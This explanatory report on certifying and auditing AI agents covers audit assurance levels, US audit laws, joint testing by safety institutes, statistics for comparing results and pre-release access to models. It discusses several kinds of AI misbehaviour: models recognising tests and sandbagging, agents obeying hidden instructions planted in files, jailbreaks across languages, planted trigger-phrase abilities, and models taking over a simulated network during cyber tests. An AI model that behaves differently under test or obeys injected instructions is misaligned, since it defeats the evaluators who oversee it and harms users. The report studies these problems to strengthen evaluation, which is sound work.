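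The certifier has to set the rule before testing starts and count every attempt. Otherwise a developer could repeat the test until the agent passes. An agent with a 5% failure rate has about an even chance of completing 59 trials without a failure at least once in 14 attempts.

#### When the runs are not independent

The calculation works only if each run provides new information. Suppose the tester writes 30 tasks and runs each one ten times. If the agent always does the same thing on the same task, the 300 runs contain only 30 separate results, and the limit rises from 1% to about 9.5%. In practice, agents vary somewhat between attempts, so the true figure would be between the two. Tasks generated from one template cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice because the tasks look different.

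#### When testers do not try hard enough

The tasks must also resemble the situations in which the agent might fail. In the example, testers might give the agent clear instructions, but a customer might tell it to finish by Friday "whatever it takes", or an attacker might hide instructions in a file it reads. Good capability elicitation would include such cases.

Someone who wants the agent to misbehave can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 69 attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once. A failure rate per run therefore understates the risk of deliberate misuse, and the requirement should instead limit what an attacker can achieve in a stated number of hours or attempts.

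#### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use, or it may perform badly on purpose to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people spotted tests more easily when the task involved an agent.

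Those models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may well be better at recognising tests. Recognising a test also doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it. But if the coding agent recognised 80% of the 299 runs as tests and behaved perfectly in those, only about 60 runs would show how it acts when it believes the work is real. The tester could then justify a limit of about 5%, not 1%, and would have no simple way to know that the limit had changed.

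Testers can make simulations more realistic, or look inside the model for signs that it is holding back. They can also compare the test with normal use. If the agent never enters a forbidden system in the simulation but customers' logs show that it sometimes does, the test has failed to predict the agent's behavior, whatever the cause. An auditor can make that comparison only if the developer has kept the logs.

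### The records an auditor needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* has a long list of material that auditors might ask for. For the coding agent, the essential records would be these:

- The exact model version that the testers used, and evidence that customers receive the same one.
- The settings, including standing instructions, tools, memory, filters, usage limits and any rule that sends some requests to a different model.
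- Logs of all test runs, with samples of logs from training and from normal use.
- The safeguards in force, along with test results for the agent without them, which show what could happen if they failed.
- A list of models in internal use, with who uses them and what permissions they have.
- Incident reports, internal risk assessments and notes of the decision to release the agent.

With these records, the auditor can find out whether the 299 runs were the first ones carried out or were selected from a larger set for their results. The incident reports might show that the agent once entered a customer's payroll server, and the release notes might show that a manager knew about it. If a developer refuses to hand over a record without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as auditors do in other fields.

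In a December 2025 survey of the field, few outside testers had anything like this access. Most had only the access that ordinary users had. Some companies did not name their outside evaluators, so nobody could ask those evaluators what they had done.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors could both report that they found no break-ins after doing very different amounts of checking. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that difference visible. In the table, an API is the interface through which outside software uses a model.

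| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internal workings, safety documents, sample logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
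| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The costs are rough estimates. The dates are forecasts made in January 2026, and those for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. In the example, the auditor could conclude that testers found no break-ins during three weeks of work through the API. The auditor could also find a dangerous ability that appears under standard tests, or an obvious mismatch between a policy and the documents, but would probably miss an ability that takes skill to draw out and could not determine whether staff follow the documents. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call this an audit. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage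 risk report among the first examples. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models.

At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. They repeat a sample of the developer's tests, interview staff from several departments and check that the model on sale is the one they examined. They could conclude that the developer's results were genuine and that the developer followed its own release procedure. This is enough to catch carelessness and the selective reporting of good results. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

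An AAL-3 audit lasts for years, and someone other than the company must pay for it. The lead auditor may examine any system or decision, and could account for the company's computing power to confirm that it had carried out no secret training run above an agreed size. Even so, a very suspicious party would not rely on the result when the stakes were very high, because elaborate deception could still defeat the monitoring.

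AAL-4 is meant for a suspicious party. Several independent teams would inspect hardware and buildings at short notice and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The auditors could determine whether a company had kept to agreed limits even if it tried hard to cheat, including with fairly small hidden training runs. The paper borrows this standard from arms control and mentions agreements between the United States and China as a possible use.

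Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies, for instance those that came within three months of the best systems during the previous year. They do not yet assign the two highest levels to any company, but they want companies to begin trials.

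AAL-2 seems to be the lowest level that could support a certificate for the coding agent, because at AAL-1 the auditor has only the developer's word that customers receive the version that passed. A million dollars would also be only 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million, the size at which audits become compulsory in Illinois.

### What current rules require

American states have moved faster than the federal government, but most of their deadlines are still ahead. The table includes the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

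| Rule | Whom it covers | What an outsider examines | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Takes effect January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want state designation | Nothing compulsory | Criteria due by January 2028 |
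| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Nothing compulsory for developers | Registry due by January 2029 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | The riskiest models, with exceptions | In use, voluntary |
| White House accord | Six companies | Whether internal controls work as intended | Signed, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developers | Compliance, and for the very largest also whether precautions are adequate | Not passed |

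Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law's revenue threshold applies to the previous year's revenue. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the first audits are due from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies.

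The developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses internally. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, which describes the bill before it became law, says the auditor checks whether the developer follows the framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are serious gaps. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the auditor must have suitable experience and access to all necessary materials. According to a fact sheet from Carahsoft, a technology supplier, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

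Cooley (2026) sees a shift here from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its procedures work. That is progress, but the developer still writes the framework. An auditor could check an agent against a framework that set a 1% limit on break-ins, but a developer whose framework only promised to "monitor cyber risks" could pass without measuring anything. Wilson Sonsini reads the law as requiring an audit of the framework duties, which would leave the auditor little room to object that a framework is too weak.

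California's SB 813, signed by the governor on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. This is close to accreditation, since the agency judges the auditor and not the model. Developers don't have to hire these organizations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows an auditor to accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

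From 1 January 2029, the second Californian law, AB 1405, will bar anyone from offering or conducting the audits it covers without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must avoid financial and employment ties that could bias them, and the public can report misconduct. At a hearing on an earlier draft, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. Citizen Portal quotes her warning that a registry without clear standards "will breed distrust". Her concern about the order of events was reasonable, but the state will be writing its criteria for expert auditors a year before the registry is due, and those could fill part of the gap.

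Brundage and colleagues compared the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI with the frontier AI laws of California and New York. They found that the code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while the state laws fully cover only information security. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter write a framework and send the EU AI Office a report on each model in its scope. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception could excuse many models from outside testing while good evaluators are scarce. But the European arrangement is still stronger than a published summary alone, because the report goes to a regulator that can ask questions.

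The White House accord has the broadest language and the weakest obligations. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive their reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single test method. The companies will meet to set standards themselves. If they chose methods from the safety institutes, an auditor in another country could understand the results, but the accord does not require them to do so.

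None of these rules is known to set both a common test and a numerical pass mark, which a certifier would need. California offers the clearest route for outside methods to come into use. Its agency must consider standards from governments and international bodies. It should also, where practicable, allow the use of audits that companies commissioned for very similar requirements elsewhere. A test method from the International Network could be used in California through either provision if auditors could show that it met the state's criteria.

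### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would settle more of this than any state law. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer counts as "large" if it also has gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years. Large developers would need an annual audit of their compliance with their own frameworks, much as in Illinois.

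A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, and could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for having frameworks judged on their adequacy without writing detailed technical standards into law. That flexibility is useful while tests change so quickly, but verifiers would have to set their own pass marks, and two of them could easily choose different ones.

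The House referred the bill to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as still pending there in September. Its sponsors' positions have since diverged. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, which could have displaced the Illinois audits before they began. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, but according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), she had not published the full text ten days later.

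Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would add audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. Any bill not passed by January 2027 lapses when the new Congress begins. Democrats will then have majorities in both houses, so audits seem more likely to become federal law than they did in the summer, though perhaps under another title. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

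### The danger of false confidence

A common objection to certifying AI is that buyers will see a seal and stop asking questions. The coding agent's certificate could be accurate and still mislead a hospital that connects the agent to systems the test never included. The company might also have lied, and an audit at one of the lower assurance levels would probably not detect it. Auditors' financial incentives are another concern. Brundage and colleagues point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries, and California will allow auditors to take payment from the companies they assess.

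The usual reply is that a certificate can make a narrow claim. It might state that version 4.2, with its standard safeguards, entered no forbidden system in 299 simulated programming tasks, and that an AAL-2 audit confirmed that customers receive this version. A careful buyer would see that this certificate doesn't cover medical equipment. California's legislators took a similarly narrow view. The state must announce that its audit criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, and in a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed the state's standards will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

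The reply works well for insurers, regulators and other certifiers, who will read the whole document. It works less well for everyone else, because advertisements will shorten the claim to "certified". Certifiers can limit this by letting a company use their mark only beside the full claim and the assurance level. But they can't make a narrow claim true if the test behind it was poor, and a model that recognises tests could earn an impressive certificate by behaving differently when tested.

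Refusing to certify agents would not remove the false confidence, though. Customers already buy agents based on the developer's own safety claims, and most customers cannot check the logs.

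## Making tests by different institutes comparable

Two institutes could apply the same 299-run rule to the same coding agent and reach opposite verdicts, because one might give the agent more time or count a half-finished break-in that the other ignores. Since November 2024 the International Network has held three joint testing exercises to learn how much such choices affect results. The third had two parts, which the table lists separately.

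| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks | 14, on one benchmark | US, UK and Singapore |
| Multilingual, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Up to 699 prompts per language | 10 | Singapore, with reruns by Japan and Australia |
| Agents: fraud and leaks, July 2025 | Two unnamed agents, two unnamed judges | 156 per language | 9 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
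| Agents: cyber, July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking exercises | Not compared | UK, Australia and the EU AI Office |

The United States helped lead the pilot but is not listed among the participants in either 2025 exercise. AISI's account of the Network's July 2026 meeting mentions no fourth exercise.

### Three institutes and one maths test

The pilot is the best evidence on whether different institutes get the same results, because three of them tested the same model and published their scores side by side. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, and benchmarks that were probably already too easy for good models. Easy benchmarks were acceptable because the aim was to study the testing. Staff met weekly in October and November 2024 to compare their work.

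| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

GSM8K consists of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. When the institutes shared their code and logs, they traced the differences to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to how their software extracted the final answer from the text. A model that reaches the length limit before stating its answer gets no credit, even if its arithmetic is correct.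 After the corrections, the scores from Singapore and the United States were 0.2 points apart.

SQuAD2.0 is a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer. Its F1 score gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one. The institutes varied their prompts on purpose. The American team spent extra time on detailed instructions and scored 9.4 points more than the British team. The error margins were below half a point, so chance cannot explain the gap. Neither score was wrong, since the British one shows roughly how the model performs with plain instructions and the American one shows what it can do after some work on the prompt. But a regulator who saw only the two scores might conclude that the institutes had tested different models.

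Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But every worked example was in English, so part of the gap may come from the test.

### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gave the full results. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). A third language model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Staff at the participating institutes then graded the answers in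 their own languages, and their grades overrode the model's when the two differed.

People accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. On average, results in every language came within about 10–15% of those in English, but some individual gaps were much larger. Japan's institute found that attacks using conflicting instructions to mislead one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. A Japanese regulator would have learned very little about that risk from a good English test report.

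The choice of grader also affected the results. The judge model's grades differed from human grades on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). In a typical disagreement, the tested model opened with a warning but then gave harmful advice, and the judge marked the answer as acceptable.

Relying on an automated judge could distort a certificate. In Japan's results for two models on 400 Japanese prompts, human graders found 81 of one model's answers and 30 of the other's unacceptable, but the judge caught only 41 and 11 of these. An institute that relied on the judge would have reported failure rates of about 10% and 3% instead of 20% and 7.5%. The judge never rejected an answer that the human graders accepted, which makes it useful for screening. But the graders could see its verdicts, which may have made them less willing to overrule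 a rejection.

Human graders also disagreed with each other. A French grader thought that an answer about disabling copyright protection gave enough detail to act on, while an English grader found a similar answer too vague to be useful. A prompt about *The Waste Land* posed a legal problem for Canadian graders because T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a request that might be an infringement elsewhere was harmless there. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, so differences between graders could account for up to a fifth.

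Most of the results come from a single run. Singapore ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, and found the results consistent enough to continue.

### The agent exercise

The third exercise appeared in time for the Network's July 2025 meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail.

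Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. Other requests were careless, such as one to post a list of tweets that included a password. The agent passed if it refused the harmful tasks and either did the rest safely or asked for clarification when it needed to. Refusing an innocent task counted as a failure.

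The larger, closed model passed about 46% of tasks on average across languages, and the smaller, open one about 23%. These rates are hard to interpret because the agents were often incompetent, and a certifier would want to know whether an agent had resisted an attack or failed to understand it. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. In Farsi, the smaller model did 8 points better than in English on the tasks about sensitive information. The Canadian team suspected that the model could not follow the hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected models to become less safe in that language as they became more capable.

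The teams also calculated pass rates differently. For the larger model in English, the Canadian chapter gives a pass rate of 57.1% (89 of 156 tasks), while the French chapter gives 60%. The French team may have left out runs that graders had marked as impossible to assess. Without eight such runs, 89 passes would come to 60%.

Two judge models graded the agents alongside people. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that their average disagreement with the human graders was about 23% and 28%. The judges were more lenient than the humans for most languages. Newer judges may well do better, but an institute would have to show that before anyone relied on them.

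#### The cyber tests

Britain led the cyber part. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office gave the two open models, labelled E and F, 40 professional-level hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. They agreed on a starting set-up of ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Each institute then varied different settings.

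The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than any setting did. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in about 68% of its attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench. Neither changing the prompt nor removing a tool made a significant difference in the main statistical analysis, and doubling the token budget barely improved the success rate.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was harder to compare across models. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while Model F's score was much less sensitive. The testers thought the models' other sampling settings might explain this, because Model F's settings put tighter limits on randomness. The same temperature therefore probably did not make the two models' outputs equally random.

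In their list of key findings, Seah and colleagues appear to swap the models and describe Model F as the sensitive one. The British institute's summary has the same mistake. A certifier who read only the summary would take extra care with the wrong model.

Some failures were due mainly to faults in the tests. The instructions for one task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of Model F's. A capable model could have worked around these faults, but an institute that repaired the tasks first would probably get a higher score from the same model than one that did not.

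The main cyber results compare models, benchmarks and settings, but they do not show whether Britain and Australia would get the same score from the same test. A regulator would need to know this before accepting one country's result in place of the other's.

### British and American tests before release

Even the closest partners, the British and American institutes, have not established whether their test results are comparable. In December 2024 they tested OpenAI's o1 during a limited period before its release and shared their findings with the company. NIST described their tests as "separate but complementary". Dividing the work makes sense when access is brief, but two institutes that run different tests learn little about whether their results would match.

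The two institutes have since moved towards shared methods. Their staff wrote a joint paper on analysing test logs, and both institutes contributed to the Network's consensus on evaluation. Work on methods is also less vulnerable to interruptions like the one in September 2026, because it can use models that anyone can download.

### What the Network agrees on

In February 2026, the Network published the outcome of its San Diego meeting in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed on eight points. Evaluators should state their objective in advance, explain their choices well enough for others to repeat the test, and match the settings to the purpose. They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, and include estimates of uncertainty. Reports should describe each evaluation separately and give headline findings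 that a non-specialist can understand. Tests should also take account of different languages and cultures.

NIST (2026) called the consensus preliminary and said it reflected many of the American centre's own efforts. NIST also said the centre would keep advocating for US interests in the Network.

Five questions remained open:

- Should a test start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how the ability in question could lead to real harm?
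- What should evaluators do first when money and time are short?
- What should they disclose?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them?

The members' papers of July 2026 covered three of these questions but not the template, which may be the most urgent for certification. In the pilot, the token limit was one cause of a 6.5-point gap, and a foreign certifier could not have identified this cause from a report that omitted the limit.

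### The 2026 guidance as a procedure

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has turned part of this consensus into a procedure. Its July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, covers tests that use existing benchmarks and automatic grading.

Suppose British and Canadian testers want to use a benchmark of 200 questions to measure how well a model finds flaws in software. They would go through six steps.

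1. Set the objective. The testers write down what they want to know and why, and define the ability precisely. "Good at security" is too vague, but they can score "names the flaw in a short piece of code".
2. Choose the benchmark. They read some of the questions, check that these are neither too easy nor too hard, and consider whether the model may have seen them in training. A human score on the same questions gives them a point of comparison.
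3. Fix the settings and the scoring. They record the temperature, the amount of reasoning, the company that hosts the model and whether its safeguards are on. They also plan several trials per question. If a language model does the grading, people grade a sample as well.
4. Improve the prompts on separate questions. The testers might experiment with 4 questions, tune their prompts on 146 and keep 50 for the final score. They do not look at those 50 while tuning. The Network calls a failure to separate the sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.
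5. Run the test and keep the logs. A small trial comes first. The testers then save every input and output with the versions of the model and the code, and label each run as debugging, tuning or final.
6. Debug throughout. They read transcripts, above all those of failed runs, and look for refusals, formatting errors, cheating (such as finding the answers online) and remarks that show the model has recognised the test. If the score is far from the developer's own, the host may be serving a weakened version of the model.

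These steps would have prevented or exposed most of the problems in the joint exercises. Reading failed transcripts would have revealed the wrong filename, and grading a sample by hand would have revealed a lenient judge.

However, step 4 makes the final score less precise because it leaves only 50 questions for it. A model that answers 30 of them correctly scores 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points, so two institutes could hardly tell whether their results agreed. The proportions are only a rule of thumb, and testers with a larger benchmark can keep more questions for the final score. The conflict between good elicitation and precise comparison will be worst for small, specialised benchmarks.

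The Network also advises that scoring criteria should always be the same when testers compare models, but that prompts may differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may work poorly for another. Under this advice, the British and American teams in the pilot could both have defended their reading scores. A certification scheme would have to go further and set a fixed amount of effort, for example by allowing each laboratory 40 hours (an invented figure) of prompt work and the same token budget. The right budget will change with the models. The guidance cites later British work on cyber tasks in which larger budgets raised success rates, so the 2025 finding that extra tokens barely helped may no longer hold.

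#### The American document behind it

Much of the detail comes from NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the first public draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft has three parts, on objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The Network's guidance covers similar topics to the first two parts but does not cover interpreting results. In July, the guidance still linked to the NIST draft.

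This division is inconvenient for certifiers, because whether they issue a certificate depends on how they interpret the results. They could follow the American advice on analysis, but NIST can revise it without asking the Network's other members, so a mutual recognition agreement would have to name a fixed version.

The Network's guidance also excludes human uplift studies, which a claim about chemical weapons might need, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. These are the kinds of test that matter most in the earlier examples. Many of the guidance's steps would work for the coding agent, but it refers readers to other sources, including the NIST draft, for problems specific to agents.

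### Telling agreement from chance

Suppose the British and Canadian institutes follow a common protocol to test whether a model can break into a simulated company network without human help. The British testers see 12 successes in 60 runs (20%), and the Canadian testers see 21 in 60 (35%). If a certificate required a rate below 30%, the model would qualify on the British result but not on the Canadian one.

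The gap is 15 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance if the institutes repeated the whole exercise, is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 60 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 60) ≈ 0.080, or 8 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about −1 to 31 points. It includes both zero and a gap of 30 points, so the data do not show whether the institutes differ. Sixty runs are too few to tell, because even if the true rates were 20% and 35%, a comparison of this size would detect the difference less than half the time.

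To show that their results agree, the institutes first have to decide how large a gap they can accept. If they choose 10 points, they can use an equivalence test, which assumes that the gap is at least 10 points unless the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −10 and +10. The interval is 90% because the test allows a 5% risk of error on each side.

If the true rate is 25% at both institutes, the number of independent runs that each needs for an 80% chance of passing is

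*n* = 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.10² ≈ 320.

The value 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of wrongly declaring agreement, and 1.282 comes from the 80% chance of success. With 320 runs each, the institutes would pass if their observed rates were within about 4 points of each other. Halving the acceptable gap to 5 points would quadruple the number of runs to nearly 1,300 each.

An allowed gap of ten percentage points may be too generous. If the limit is 30% and the model's true rate is 25%, a 10-point disagreement could easily reverse the verdict. The acceptable gap should depend on how close the model is to the limit, so borderline models will need the most testing.

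The institutes can reduce the work by using the same tasks. If both run the same 40 tasks eight times each, task difficulty affects both equally, and they may need fewer than 320 runs. But the result would show only that they agree on those 40 tasks. NIST has proposed statistical models that in many cases measure this kind of uncertainty more precisely, and illustrated them with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. British researchers built a similar tool, which the testers used in the agent exercise.

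Repeating the tests will not reveal a mistake that both institutes share. If both use the task with the wrong filename, their scores may match exactly and still be too low.

### Proficiency testing

Laboratories in other fields check for such mistakes with proficiency testing. An organiser sends several laboratories the same item, such as bottles of water from one batch, without telling them how much lead it contains. Each laboratory measures the lead, and the organiser compares its result with a reference value. A common score is

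*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*,

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the reference value and *σ* is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score of 3 or more in either direction calls for correction. Accreditation bodies use these scores as evidence that a laboratory is competent.

The pilot's maths results illustrate this. If the American score of 96.4% is the reference and the allowed spread is two points (both arbitrary choices), Singapore's first result would get a score of about −3.3, which would prompt an investigation. Its corrected result would get −0.1, and the British result −0.8.

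On the reading test, the same method would give the British result a score of −4.7, although the British testers had made no mistake. They had chosen plainer prompts. The laboratories would therefore need a common protocol, or they would be marked down for legitimate choices.

To compare their tests, institutes would also need a test item that stays the same across laboratories. Copies of an open model come close if every laboratory runs them the same way. This is harder to ensure with a hosted model because different hosts can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns.

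Finding a reference value is the hardest part, because a model's score depends on the effort that testers put in, whereas the lead content of water is the same however well it is measured. The organiser could use the average of all the laboratories' results, but if most of them made the same mistake, the one that avoided it would get the worst score. It could instead pay one strong team to study the model for months and use that team's best result. It could also train a model with a hidden ability, for example to solve certain problems only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, and see which laboratories find it. That would test elicitation directly, though a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one learned in ordinary training.

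The tasks should be new to both the laboratories and the model. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new NIST programme that tests models on data hidden from them and will start with large models that process images as well as text. The programme assesses models, not laboratories, but an organiser of proficiency tests could also use hidden data.

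Grading would need a separate round. The organiser could send every laboratory the same agent transcripts and compare the laboratories' verdicts with those an expert panel had agreed on beforehand. The Network took a step in this direction when Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grading of the English agent tasks. The organiser could also include a few broken tasks to see which laboratories read their logs.

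A laboratory might be excellent at testing models on maths questions but poor at testing agents, so the organiser would have to run separate rounds for each kind of test, and accreditation would have to list the rounds a laboratory had passed. The rounds for agents would be the most expensive. At 2.5 million tokens per run, 320 runs could use up to 800 million tokens per laboratory. If one person had to read every transcript and spent half an hour on each, the grading would take four weeks.

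## Access to models and protection of what is shared

Institutes can practise on models that anyone can download, but most certificates would cover models that only their developers hold. To test one of these before release, an institute needs the developer's permission or a law that compels the developer to cooperate. The institute then learns things that the developer, the institute's own government and its foreign partners may each want to withhold from others.

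### What an institute needs from a developer

On 1 December 2026 the British institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was the institute's hardest cyber test so far. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started on a machine with network access but no login for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research department. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The test depended on several kinds of help from OpenAI.

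OpenAI said that the institute had worked with a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. Early testing is valuable because the developer can still change the model. An August 2026 article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the institute found more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before launch. But such fixes mean that the released model differs from the one the institute tested, so a certifier would need at least a short second round of testing on the final version.

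OpenAI also switched off the models' safeguards. The public versions refuse many requests for help with attacks, so testing only those could confuse refusal with inability. Attackers may later find a way round the refusals, or steal the model and remove them. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on good practice, recommends testing a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without refusing, and training it further on the skill in question. Testing how well the safeguards hold requires the public version too.

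If the developer shows the institute its internal test results and staff complaints, the testers can go straight to the weak spots. Otherwise, they may spend half of a short visit finding out what the company already knew.

Time and computing power limit how much testing an institute can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the median was 42.6 hours and $429. Newspapers reported about five hours and $50 for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably for one quick run. At GPT-6 Astra's pace, a tester with one copy of the network could finish three runs in a week. Sixty runs in that week would take 20 copies in parallel and about $26,000 of model use. The model use is cheap, but staff time is expensive. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity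 test* (2026), and the models solved it the first time the institute used it.

### Permission and legal power

Britain's institute relies on companies' permission for access to their models. CEPA lists voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This has worked better than one might expect of a voluntary arrangement, partly because the institute hired people the companies respect and partly because it finds flaws the companies want to fix.

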